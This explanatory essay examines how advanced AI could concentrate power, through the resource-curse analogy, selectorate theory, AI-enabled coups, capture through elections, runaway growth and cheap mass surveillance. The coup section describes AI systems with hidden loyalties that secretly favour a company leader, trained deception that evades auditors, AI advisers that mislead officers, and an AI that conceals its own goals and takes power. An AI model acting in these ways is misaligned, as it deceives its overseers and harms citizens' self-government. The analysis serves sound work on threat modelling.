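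Resource wealth can also make people better off while weakening their political position. Smith (2013) examined major resource discoveries since 1950 in countries that had not been resource-rich before. Income per person rose and stayed higher, education improved and fewer infants died, but democratic institutions became weaker. This supports the intelligence curse's claim that people will lose political power much better than its claim that governments will stop investing in them.

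### Why Norway did well

Norway is the usual counterexample. It has been one of the world's larger oil exporters for decades, and its economy has grown much faster than those of most other industrialised countries, according to Holden (2013) in *Avoiding the resource curse the case Norway*. Under a rule adopted in 2001, oil and gas revenue goes into a savings fund, and the government may spend only the fund's expected real return, then estimated at 4% a year (Economic Research Forum, 2018). Drago and Laine value the fund at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for every Norwegian. A 4% return would be more than $12,000 per person per year.

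Norway was already well governed when it found oil. It had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with little corruption, working courts and a press that scrutinised the government. The Gulf Research Blog adds that it had industrialised early and found oil late. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) suggests that being democratic before finding oil matters in other countries too. The study compared each of 12 countries that gained oil wealth with a weighted mix of similar countries that had not. In most cases the oil country ended up less democratic than its comparison, but democracy was not harmed in countries that were already highly democratic.

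This is encouraging for the United States and Europe, and much less so for China. But it doesn't show that a democracy would survive powerful AI, because Norway's government still needed its people. About 70% of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and it needs workers for its hospitals and soldiers for its army. Even the rulers of the worst-governed oil states depend on soldiers and officials. No country has yet had a government that could do without nearly everybody.

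Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil for this reason, and because oil runs out. Saudi Arabia is building other industries, and has given women more freedom in the process, partly because it can't rely on oil forever. AI revenue has no such end date. But an AI company soon loses its customers if it stops improving its models, while an oil field keeps its value even if its owner does little. If Goldstein and Salib are right that competition will keep profit margins at about 1%, AI companies will have little profit for a government to tax. The government would have to tax the owners of chips, energy and land instead, which may be easier because land and power stations can't move abroad.

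### When it is cheaper to concede

Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two oil states, show how differently rulers with similar wealth can treat their people. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat governed each from the 1970s onwards. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, attribute the difference to fear of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion and needed to win people over, whereas a ruler who faces no such threat can keep the money.

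The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson give a general account of such concessions. An elite that faces a possible revolution can repress it or give people enough to make them stop, and it concedes when repression would leave it worse off. But unrest is usually temporary, and once it ends the elite can take back what it gave. People know this, so they may refuse a one-off payment. Giving them the vote is a more believable promise because it lets them decide on later payments themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson explain much of the extension of voting rights in nineteenth-century Europe this way.

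In an invented example, an elite has an income of 100. Keeping the public content costs 25, while repressing it costs 40 in soldiers, police and lost production. A selfish elite gives the public enough to keep it content, because that saves 15. If AI cuts the cost of repression to 10, through cheaper surveillance and machines that replace soldiers and striking workers, the same elite would save 15 by repressing the public instead.

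AI would probably also make the elite much richer. If its income grows to 1,000 and the other costs stay the same, repression is still 15 cheaper, but that saving is only 1.5% of its income. An elite with slight goodwill, or one that would rather not live among checkpoints and resentful neighbours, would pay the extra 15 to avoid repression.

| | Elite income | Cost of conceding | Cost of repression | Extra cost of conceding, as a share of income |
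|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 25 | 40 | none: conceding saves 15 |
| Cheap repression | 100 | 25 | 10 | 15% |
| Cheap repression and a richer elite | 1,000 | 25 | 10 | 1.5% |
| The same, but people expect a quarter of elite income | 1,000 | 250 | 10 | 24% |

The last row shows that much depends on what people would accept. Conceding becomes easy as the elite gets richer if people want a fixed standard of living, but never does if they want a fixed share. Even a modest standard of living could become more expensive to provide because it requires land and housing, and AI doesn't create more land in places like central London.

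Rivalry between states could also put generous ones at a disadvantage. Drago and Laine warn that a country which taxes its AI companies to pay everyone an income may fall behind one that doesn't. How far it falls behind depends on the share given away. Suppose an elite that reinvests all its income sees that income grow by 18% a year, Korinek and Suh's figure for a fully automated economy, and that giving away a share of income cuts the growth rate by the same share. Giving away 1.5% every year would leave the elite about 11% poorer after 50 years than a rival that gave nothing, and giving away 24% would leave it about 85% poorer. A state could probably survive an 11% gap, but an 85% gap might determine who wins a war.

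The example also leaves out political power, and money doesn't measure what an elite loses by sharing it. An elite might gladly pay 25 to keep the public content and still refuse it a vote, because voters could later raise the amount to 250. Goodwill of this size makes poverty less likely but does little to protect people's political power. People who can no longer threaten anyone also have no way to hold the elite to its goodwill, so it isn't a promise in Acemoglu and Robinson's sense.

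### Whose support a ruler has to buy

Acemoglu and Robinson's elite worries about a popular uprising. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and other political scientists developed selectorate theory, which focuses on the group whose support a leader needs to stay in office, called the winning coalition. In a military dictatorship it may be a few hundred officers and officials, and in a democracy it is roughly the number of voters needed to win an election. Leaders reward the coalition and can neglect everyone else.

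The size of the coalition affects how a leader rewards its members. With $1 billion to spend and a coalition of 1,000, a leader can give every member $1 million. A leader who needs 10 million voters could give each only $100, so it makes more sense to build roads and clinics that all of them can use. People outside the coalition can use the roads too. In this theory, democracies provide more public services, even if their leaders are no kinder, because those leaders need too many people to bribe them individually.

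If AI replaced 900 of the dictator's 1,000 supporters, the dictator could pay the other 100 the same as before and keep $900 million. The remaining supporters might demand more, because an engineer who can shut down the drones is much harder to replace than one colonel among many. Either way, the public gets nothing from the savings. In their work on oil states, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith likewise predict that rulers with plenty of resource income and few necessary supporters will neglect the population, as happened in Equatorial Guinea.

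In a democracy, the law determines how large a coalition a leader needs to hold power. A voter who loses her job to automation still has one vote, and candidates still need it. Automation therefore doesn't shrink that coalition unless somebody changes the rules, ignores them or makes election results easier to manipulate. This is a serious objection to applying the oil comparison directly to the United States.

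### Would people literally get nothing?

The bleakest outcome Drago and Laine describe is that most people can't earn enough to survive and nobody helps them. But Laine had argued earlier that, with sufficiently strong AI, material comfort was not the main worry. He imagined American billionaires giving 1% of their wealth to people in other countries. Once that wealth had doubled about 16 times, measured by how much of people's needs it could meet, the 1% would be enough to give every person on Earth $500,000.

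The calculation implies that the billionaires start with about $6 trillion. One per cent of that is $60 billion, or less than $8 for each of 8 billion people. Sixteen doublings multiply it by 65,536, which gives $500,000. How long this takes depends entirely on growth:

| Growth of billionaire wealth | Time for one doubling | Time for 16 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 35 years | 560 years |
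| 18% a year | 4.2 years | 67 years |
| 100% a year | 1 year | 16 years |

Laine had in mind an economy that doubles within months. With slower growth, people would need help long before small gifts could provide it. Even $10,000 per person would take between ten and eleven doublings, or over 40 years at 18% a year. So people probably wouldn't be left with nothing in a very rich future, but some could have nothing for decades before then. During those decades, government decisions would matter more than what billionaires could eventually afford to give.

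Governments and owners can also act out of goodwill, which neither model includes. Rich countries pay for people who will never work again, such as pensioners with severe dementia, and many officials would do so even if no election depended on it. Drago and Laine's claim that the powerful don't care about people "out of the goodness of their heart" is too strong as a general statement. But goodwill can be unreliable even where voters have power. In 2021, the US Congress expanded a tax credit for families with children, and child poverty fell by almost half. Congress let the expansion lapse, and child poverty more than doubled the next year.

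Laine's main concern was that society would stop changing. At present, people with little money can beat people with a lot of it, because talent is hard to buy. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin. SpaceX started two years later with much less money and overtook it, which Laine attributes to its intense culture and exceptional staff. If a company can rent as many copies of the best AI engineer as it likes, the richer company wins, and an outsider with a good idea has nothing to offer that an investor can't already buy.

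People would therefore keep roughly the social and economic position they held when AI took over. Laine imagines that a person's standing might depend on having had an uncle at OpenAI, much as it once depended on an ancestor who fought in the right battle. At best, he thinks, the result would resemble a richer, more unequal and completely static Norway. Nobody would be poor, but people's positions would be locked in. This outcome requires property rights to survive the transition, and they may not. A government could seize the AI companies, or owners could lose control of their AI, and shares held in 2026 would then count for little.

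### People in countries that own no AI

Laine's billionaires gave to foreigners, who would depend on goodwill much more than Americans. A Kenyan nurse can't vote in an American election or strike against an American company that doesn't employ her. Governments would find it hard to extend a basic income to people who aren't citizens, and Laine doubts that even the United States would do it under anything like its current politics. He also expects rich countries to admit fewer immigrants, since they would no longer need the workers.

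Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so there are about 23 times as many people elsewhere. In the invented example, if an American elite with an income of 1,000 spends 25 on providing for its own public, the same standard for everyone else would cost 575, more than half its income. That spending wouldn't save the elite the cost of repression, because it could ignore most of these people. Its income would have to reach about 57,500 before providing for them cost only 1% of it. Every American could therefore live comfortably on AI revenue for a long time before anyone paid the same to the rest of the world.

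People in countries without AI could go on farming, building and trading with each other, at least as long as foreign companies didn't outbid them for land and energy. Competition between AI companies could also give them cheap medical advice, teaching and engineering. But these countries would have trouble paying for imports. A country that sells clothing or call-centre work to pay for fuel and medicine would lose its customers to machines. Countries with copper or lithium would still have something to sell, although their governments might keep the proceeds. A country that hosts data centres or sits on an important supply route could also charge for that.

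Their own governments may not protect them either. Laine notes that only about 13% of the world's people live in liberal democracies, while 27% live in closed autocracies, which have no meaningful elections. If foreign AI can run the mines and the police, a ruler there may need the population even less than Equatorial Guinea's president did.

### The permanent underclass and the vote

In the United States, much of this debate is about the "permanent underclass", people whose work has lost its value and who therefore have no chance of moving up. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in his July 2026 essay on Windows on Theory that voters would not let this happen while the country remains a democracy. He adds that economic disruption on this scale would come with a large increase in growth, which could pay for a much bigger safety net while reducing the national deficit.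 He expects policies to be better if governments plan them early than if they improvise during a backlash.

The invented example supports him on affordability, since helping people takes a shrinking share of a growing income. Selectorate theory supports him on motive, since an unemployed person's vote counts as much as any other. Laine is more doubtful about redistribution. He draws on Walter Scheidel's history *The Great Leveler*, which attributes the large past reductions in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and hardly any to peaceful political choice. But voters could prevent an impoverished underclass without making wealth much more equal. Many countries built pensions and public health care in peacetime while the rich stayed rich. Preventing a comfortable underclass with no prospects would be harder, because money alone doesn't restore people's chance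 to move up.

The more fundamental reply is that democracy itself may depend on leaders needing the public. On this view, governments respect elections partly because people who were cheated could stop the economy or refuse to fight. Drago and Laine support this with an ancient example in *The Intelligence Curse*. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small class of chariot-riding warriors could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large infantry forces, and power and wealth then spread more widely. If autonomous weapons make soldiers unnecessary, they could again concentrate force in a few hands.

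Examples from the Bronze Age can't show how quickly a modern constitution would weaken. Drago and Laine say that cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia and that incentives don't determine the outcome. People have also defended democracy when it wasn't in their interest, and judges and officers sometimes obey the law simply because it is the law. The oil evidence suggests that well-established democracies can remain democratic while receiving a lot of revenue that doesn't come from their people. But all of those democracies still needed human soldiers, officials and workers, so the evidence can't settle this disagreement.

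Barak accepts part of the reply. He warns that Congress and the courts have adopted AI more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check, and that people with access to the strongest models could gain political power over those without it. His argument works best if voters secure a lasting claim on AI income while leaders still depend on them. But mass job losses are what would most likely lead voters to demand that claim, and by then they would have lost much of their power to insist on it.

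## How could a small group gain control of a government?

Like rulers, people who want to take over a government depend on soldiers and officials who could refuse to cooperate. They also need everyone who knows about the plan to stay quiet. If each person in a plot has a 1% chance of leaking it, a plot of 10 people has a 90% chance of staying secret, and a plot of 300 has a 5% chance. Replacing 290 of those 300 people with AI that never leaks would raise the chance to 90%.

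*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, examines what could happen without this limit. It assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Powerful AI does not have to be this capable, so some of the report's scenarios could come well after AI takes over most office work.

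### How coups succeed and fail

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions, even though the rest of the army could have stopped them. Davidson explains why in episode 46 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, using Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Most soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so they go along with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look settled. They take the radio station and a few important buildings, announce that the generals support them, and hope that nobody contradicts them. Some call the top commanders to a meeting and declare that everyone there has already agreed. If nobody objects, each commander has reason to think that the others support the coup.

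A tenth of an army can defeat a majority that prefers the old government if the soldiers in that majority don't know that most others agree with them. But soldiers in mature democracies are mostly loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be too, so anyone invited to join a coup expects it to fail. Forethought gives this as the reason coup attempts are rare in these countries. Other reasons may be that mature democracies are mostly rich and give ambitious people legal ways to gain power.

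Controlling the army isn't always enough to keep power. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back, because it couldn't run the country without the people who opposed it.

In an executive coup, a sitting leader removes the checks on their power one at a time, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. Along the way, opponents locked up the head of state, who got out and won re-election. Mature democracies have much less protection against this kind of coup, because each step can look legal. But the leader still needs a large coalition and must offer its members a cause they can believe in, which makes an open grab for power difficult.

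### Replacing people who might refuse

Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways AI could weaken these protections. Leaders could have AI that is openly loyal to them, AI systems could have hidden loyalties, or a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest systems.

Military robots might be made openly loyal to the head of state, which could seem reasonable because in many countries that person formally commands the armed forces. Existing military AI just follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. If robots replaced the operators and nobody changed this arrangement, no one would be left to refuse an illegal order. A threat of war could also push a government to deploy the robots before anyone had settled how they should handle illegal orders.

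Designers could train robots to put the law above the head of state. But the robots would then sometimes have to refuse an order that a commander insisted was legal, and many generals wouldn't want weapons that do this. In a constitutional crisis, courts and leaders may also disagree about what the law requires. Still, AI probably won't be blindly loyal by default, since there will be pressure to make it follow the law, especially in the army. If that pressure succeeded, AI could make coups harder. A plotter can look for one willing battalion of human soldiers, but thousands of copies of the same model would probably all refuse.

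A leader could also use loyal AI in government offices, without any robots. Barak describes a data centre full of AI tax agents, which he calls a "country of IRS agents in a datacenter", after the American tax authority and the "country of geniuses" that AI companies hope to build. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. For example, a tax office might have enough inspectors to check one return in 200. With AI it could check every return, then pursue only the mistakes made by the government's opponents. Each case might be legally sound, so a court reviewing a single case would find nothing wrong. Human inspectors would notice that the same people were being targeted, but AI agents would report this only if someone had designed them to report abuses. This requires much less advanced AI than a robot army does, so it could happen earlier.

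An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve the army or ministry that uses it while secretly favouring someone else, most likely a leader of the company that made it. In 2025, Forethought judged that the deception that researchers could train into models was basic and easy to discover. It expected this deception to become harder to detect, and worried that auditors would have weaker AI than the company they were checking. Tests will improve too, but nobody knows whether they will improve faster than the deception. Davidson points out that future tests are also a risk to the company, because somebody could examine an old model five years later and expose the plot. A president who openly demands loyal AI doesn't take that risk, because the loyalty isn't secret.

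Ordinary caution could give a small group exclusive access to powerful AI. AI companies already use new models for months before they release them. If AI began to speed up AI research, a head start of a few months could become a very large lead. Companies also have good reasons not to release a model that is extremely good at hacking, but if only a few executives or officials can use it, they gain an advantage over everyone who is supposed to check them. They could also use unreleased models to plan political strategy, find legal loopholes and persuade voters.

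Davidson doesn't expect AI to become good at political strategy as early as at coding or maths, because a computer can check whether a proof is right but not whether a political plan would work. He is also unsure whether exclusive access alone would be enough for a coup. The most obvious use would be to work out how to get loyal AI into the army and the government.

Plotters could also use AI advisers to mislead officials. If most officers relied on the same adviser, whoever controlled it could use it to tell them all at once that the rest of the army had accepted a new government. Plotters in earlier coups used radio stations for this purpose, but officers might trust an AI adviser more than a broadcast. Officers could still phone each other to check, so the deception would work best if the plotters also controlled military communications or if events moved too quickly for anyone to ask.

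### What could make a coup fail

Buying military AI from several suppliers is one protection against a coup. Davidson doesn't know of any arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage one. A manufacturer would need soldiers to operate the weapons, and because several companies supply each army, it would also have to conspire with the other suppliers. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, which makes having several suppliers more important.

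Using several suppliers protects a government only if the other suppliers' systems would defend it when one supplier's turn against it. Suppose three companies each supply a third of an army's robots, and one company's robots turn against the government during a constitutional crisis. If the other two-thirds do nothing, the plotters win. Davidson thinks even 10% could then be enough. Having three suppliers also helps much less if they all use one company's AI to design their robots, because every design could contain the same hidden loyalty.

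Close competition between AI companies makes it harder for any one of them to seize power, but it offers less protection against a head of state. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar notes that a leader could buy AI systems loyal to them personally from many competing companies, unless they all refuse. A company that refuses alone may lose the contract to a rival.

Armies are also slow to buy new technology, which gives people time to notice what is happening. Hadshar isn't reassured, because the Manhattan Project took only four or five years, and an army that has adopted AI slowly may have little practice vetting it when a war forces it to hurry. The complexity of an army is a better reason to doubt that a company could take over. Davidson expects hundreds of different AI systems to control different equipment, so a company would have to keep secret control of them all while the army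 looked for foreign sabotage. He thinks this may be impossible.

Would-be usurpers might also distrust their own AI. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, argued that a company head who can build AI with a hidden loyalty should worry that it is hiding goals of its own. Even a 5% chance of handing power to the AI, he argued, is a bad bet for someone with a comfortable life. Davidson replied that the company might be able to test the AI much better than outsiders can, and might already have accepted similar risks by selling it widely. But he agreed that a plotter would have to get the AI into the army faster than rival companies got theirs in, so fear of misalignment could hold some people back. It wouldn't stop a leader who wrongly trusted the AI. That leader could stage a successful coup and then lose power to the AI.

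Most people in power would also lose if somebody else staged a coup. Few of them can be sure they would end up in control, so Forethought thinks they could agree on protections in advance. It also thinks many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even imperfect protections could prevent most attempts.

### Losing control while elections continue

Hadshar puts more weight than Davidson on ways of concentrating power without a coup. She told 80,000 Hours that she doesn't really expect countries like the United States to take away the vote. Instead, small groups inside the parties would choose candidates with the help of AI from large technology companies, which would favour candidates who approve of those companies. Nobody would have a job, so the candidate who promised the most generous payments would win. A small group of owners would decide foreign policy and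 what the country invests in.

Money would buy influence more easily than it does now, because the rich could run more copies of an AI system instead of finding and managing more people. A company with 50 lobbyists could have the equivalent of 50,000, each working on a single clause of a bill. That wouldn't give it a thousand times the influence, because legislators have limited time and other groups would have AI too. But groups with less money could afford fewer copies, and perhaps only weaker models.

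Governments could come to depend on AI companies for services as well as tax revenue. If one company's AI paid out benefits, ran the tax system and planned the army's supplies, a minister who threatened to break up the company would be putting all of these at risk. Companies could encourage this dependence and then warn that any disruption would damage the economy. Governments already depend on electricity companies and still regulate them, and AI companies need land, electricity and legal protection from the government. Unlike an electricity company, though, an AI company might supply the system that officials use to assess what it is doing.

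Citizens would have a similar problem if they learned about politics mainly through AI. A biased system could sway them without lying, by leaving out a story or mentioning a critic last. Suppose 100 million people vote, 60 million of them ask AI about the candidates, and a slight bias leads 2% of those 60 million to switch from one candidate to the other. That moves 1.2 million votes and changes the margin by 2.4 percentage points. This could decide a close election, but it wouldn't elect a candidate whom most voters strongly opposed.

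Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, doubted that AI would have this much influence. She cited a study co-authored by Hugo Mercier, which found that most people still get their news from trusted mainstream sources and are harder to mislead than many fear. She also thought people would distrust what ChatGPT told them about OpenAI. Hadshar replied that people have learned to trust much of what they read online, and that they may need AI to keep up as events and information move faster. She was more worried about journalists and judges than about the public, because they are more important checks on power. But she accepted that AI could also make fact-checking easier and that things could turn out fine.

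Competition between AI companies would help users notice bias, since they could compare answers from several systems. They would be less likely to notice a bias that all the companies shared, for example against taxes on computing power. Competition also would not prevent the heads of several equally strong companies from making the important decisions together.

Many people who are rich and influential today would lose power in this scenario, including owners of other industries and of weaker AI companies. They could fund candidates and campaigns to stop it, but Hadshar gives several reasons why they might not. Elites often disagree even about dangers that threaten all of them, and a war or mass unemployment could distract them. They might also have trouble telling ordinary lobbying from efforts that would permanently cost them power, or they might accept the change because it made them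 richer, since anyone with capital could do very well. The last reason is the most convincing because it doesn't require anyone to be confused or deceived. Still, Hadshar expects people to fight "tooth and nail" if they can clearly see what is happening and nothing else seems more urgent.

The change could also take a generation. Qureshi suggested that the first leaders to govern an automated economy might still believe everyone deserves a say, while their successors might wonder why they should listen to people who contribute nothing to the economy. Some workers could even become more powerful for a while. If AI takes over office work before robots can do manual work, a strike by electricians or builders would be very effective. Hadshar hopes people would use this time to strengthen their institutions.

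Such a takeover would be hard to prove, because no election would have been cancelled. It would also be hard to disprove, which is a weakness of the theory. A practical test is whether voters can still get their government to do something the AI companies strongly oppose, such as raising their taxes or breaking one of them up.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country or company might also become dominant just by growing faster than everyone else, a possibility Davidson considers in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Two economies that grow by the same percentage each year keep the same relative size. But if AI can do all work, including physical work, a country can use its output to make more AI workers, which produce more output. Growth could then speed up as the economy gets larger. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth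 this much.

His simple model makes an economy's growth rate proportional to its output:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years, and k sets how strongly size affects growth. With k = 0.001, an economy of 60 initially grows at 6% a year and an economy of 40 at 4%.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
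| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Most of the gap opens in the last few years. The formula gives infinite output shortly afterwards, which is impossible, so at best it describes growth before physical limits slow it.

The leader has to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, and if other countries traded freely with each other, they would behave like one larger economy and outgrow it. Davidson thinks AI could raise the American share to about 70%, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A share that starts at a quarter can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be about 73%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

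The leader would also have to limit trade, even though no country can make everything it needs, especially advanced chips. Davidson argues that limiting trade wouldn't necessarily stop the leader. If a break in trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would still have the same share of world output, and very fast growth would soon make up the loss.

Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. Poorer countries have often grown quickly by copying inventions that were expensive to develop, and they could buy a robot and take it apart to learn how to copy it. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to foreign manufacturers. If they sold to German manufacturers, for example, the new robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block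 sales that its own companies badly wanted to make. Davidson suggests that a small group that had already staged a coup might be more willing and able to block them.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argued that secrets would be much easier to keep once AI did all the research, because no human would know them. The commenter said even a small country with a long enough head start could then outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The argument is reasonable for leaks and spies, but foreign buyers could still study the products. Other countries would also have strong reasons to intervene if they saw themselves falling permanently behind.

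A company would have an even harder time. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital, such as factories and machines, at about $400 trillion. He imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI, $1 trillion of such capital, and nine months before its rivals catch up. If its factories and robots could double their own number every month, it would end up with 2⁹ × $1 trillion = $512 trillion, more than everyone else combined. But Davidson's estimate for the period just after AI can do all work is a doubling time of about a year. At that rate the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months, and it would need more than eight years to match the rest of the world, even if the rest of the world built nothing in the meantime.

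Davidson later decided that the calculation should start after AI had rapidly improved its own software, which makes faster doubling more plausible. How fast factories could multiply remains very uncertain. The researcher Damon Binder, interviewed in the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), has argued that AI will set off an "industrial explosion". Vasco Grilo, who shared the episode on a forum, thought Binder's analyses showed that such an explosion was possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it was. Whatever the speed, the company would need land, minerals and huge amounts of electricity, which would be hard to hide. Its government would have strong security reasons to step in, and could do so as long as its own soldiers and machines still obeyed it.

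## How could AI make a population easier to control, and could that control last?

A government that nobody can vote out still has to prevent a revolt. People hide what they think, so the government doesn't know who its opponents are, and officials are afraid to pass on bad news. Watching everyone takes too many people, and the police and soldiers sent to crush an uprising may join it.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei argues that four AI tools could ease these problems: mass surveillance, strategic advice, autonomous weapons and personalised propaganda. Amodei has a stake in how people see this danger, because he heads Anthropic, which supplies AI to American intelligence and defence agencies, and he wants to keep advanced chips out of China. By "powerful AI" he means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, a higher bar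 than doing most paid work as well as people. Weaker versions of some of these tools already exist, and the rest are forecasts.

### Finding out what people think

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for what people do when they praise a government they privately hate. If nearly everyone does this, opponents can't tell how many others agree with them. Kuran used the idea to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everybody.

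Suppose ten people in a town want the government gone. The first will protest alone, the second will join one protester, the third will join two, and so on up to the tenth, who will join nine. All ten end up protesting. But if the police arrest the first person the night before, nobody protests, even though the other nine haven't changed their minds.

AI could help the police find that first person. Amodei expects powerful AI to be able to search billions of conversations, list everyone who disagrees with the government even if they never say so, and detect disloyal groups while they are still small. The government would then know how many opponents it had, but each opponent still wouldn't know how many others there were.

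In the past, controlling a population took a great many people. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff, and even more informants, for a population of some 16 million. They could not read everything, and the government fell anyway.

AI has made it cheap to read every message a population sends. If 1 billion people each sent 50 messages a day, with 20 tokens in each message, they would produce 1 trillion tokens a day. At GPT-5's 2025 launch price of $1.25 per million input tokens, a model could read them all for $1.25 million a day, or about $456 million a year. Doubling that to cover instructions, older messages and written reports brings the total to about $0.9 billion a year, or 91 cents per person. A government could probably pay less by using a smaller model for the first sort.

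Human readers would need about three minutes a day to read each person's messages. For a billion people, that adds up to 50 million hours a day, which would take more than 6 million people reading for eight hours every day of the year. At $10,000 a year each, they would cost over $60 billion a year.

Monitoring speech would cost more than monitoring messages. If people say about 15,000 words a day, transcripts of everything they say would contain 20 times as much text as their messages. Having a model read the transcripts would cost around $9 billion a year, plus the cost of microphones and transcription.

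The price of AI is no longer much of an obstacle for a large state, and China already uses AI in surveillance, including against the Uyghur minority. But a state may still lack access to people's messages, because end-to-end encryption hides them from everyone except the sender and the recipient. A government could ban encryption or order companies to hand over what they have. Amodei predicts that powerful AI could probably break into any computer system in the world, which would make encryption much less useful.

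Accuracy is a harder problem than cost. Suppose one person in 1,000 would organise against the government, and a model spots 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a country of 1 billion, it flags 900,000 organisers and almost 10 million other people, so about 92% of those flagged are false alarms. Better models would make fewer mistakes, but the government would have trouble telling which flags were wrong. Its records show whom the police arrested, not who would have rebelled, so a model trained on them may just repeat police suspicions.

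A ruthless government might not care if it arrests loyal people by mistake. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, the economist Bryan Caplan discusses the Thought Police in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, who make only one clear mistake, and points out that real totalitarian governments heavily persecuted even their loyal followers. But if the police arrest loyal people, loyalty no longer keeps anyone safe, and people have less reason to be loyal.

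People who know that AI reads their messages will stop writing what they think, so surveillance can leave the government knowing less about their views than before. But their silence also protects the government, because opponents who don't dare to talk to each other can't organise. AI surveillance is therefore likely to be better at preventing revolts than at measuring public opinion.

### Why a ruler may still be badly informed

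Ronald Wintrobe, another economist, described what he called the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler can trust them when they say they are loyal. Fear also keeps officials from reporting failures, especially their own.

A mathematical model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* shows how a dictator's decisions can get worse over time. Repression makes him safer for now but makes losing power more dangerous for him. He then values loyalty more than competence in his subordinates, and incompetent subordinates make bad decisions more likely.

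An AI adviser could be both loyal and competent. It has no career to protect, so it could report bad news, such as a failed harvest, that a human official might hide. Amodei calls the strongest version a "virtual Bismarck", after the statesman who unified Germany. It would plan diplomacy, military strategy, research and the economy, and work out how best to use the other three tools.

An AI adviser that outwits every foreign government is still mostly a forecast, and is very different from the chatbots that officials can already ask to criticise a plan. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026), which introduces a set of papers on AI in decisions to go to war, describes AI's growing role in such decisions as a prospect.

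Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could also make a dictator's information worse. They write that AI can "seriously undermine autocratic regimes by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*). This can happen because AI learns from data, and censorship and fear distort the data in a dictatorship.

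Suppose a province harvests 80 tonnes of grain for every 100 it planned, but local officials report 110 because they would lose their jobs otherwise. A model trained on several years of such reports will predict another good harvest. The ruler gets the same false figure, but he may trust it more because it comes from a computer rather than from officials who fear for their jobs.

Democracies have biased data too, but Farrell and colleagues argue that democracies are better at noticing it because people can complain. If a hiring program discriminates against a racial group, members of that group can protest and have some chance of getting it changed. In a dictatorship, much of the bias stays invisible, especially to the people at the top.

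The argument is convincing for anything people have a reason to hide, but weaker for things a government can check another way. Satellite pictures can show that a harvest has failed, but not whether the farmers would support a revolt. The article also came out before ChatGPT. A ruler today could use a model trained on text from around the world, including plenty of criticism of his own government, while denying the public access to it.

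A leader would still have to want the AI's criticism. If he punishes engineers for a model whose answers contradict his views, they will build one whose answers support them, and fear will distort the AI's answers just as it distorted the officials' reports. Ben-Ghiat (2026), writing in The New York Times, uses the term "autocratic backfire" for the results of leaders cutting themselves off from expert advice and starting to believe their own propaganda. AI can't help prevent this if the leader chooses a model for its flattering answers.

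Bad information doesn't necessarily bring a dictator down, either. Mao stayed in power after the Great Leap Forward, a mistake that caused a huge famine. A badly informed ruler with good surveillance could be very dangerous to his own people and still be hard to remove. So Farrell and his co-authors give a good reason to expect AI-assisted dictators to govern worse, but a weaker one to expect them to lose power sooner.

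### Police and soldiers who refuse

The first of Amodei's tools is a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones, which would carry out orders that human soldiers might find too cruel. He imagines it could defeat any army in the world and follow every citizen around within its own country.

Drones are already central to the war in Ukraine, but Amodei noted in January 2026 that they were not yet fully autonomous. Building a drone for every citizen would take better AI and an enormous amount of manufacturing, so this tool is the furthest of the four from what exists.

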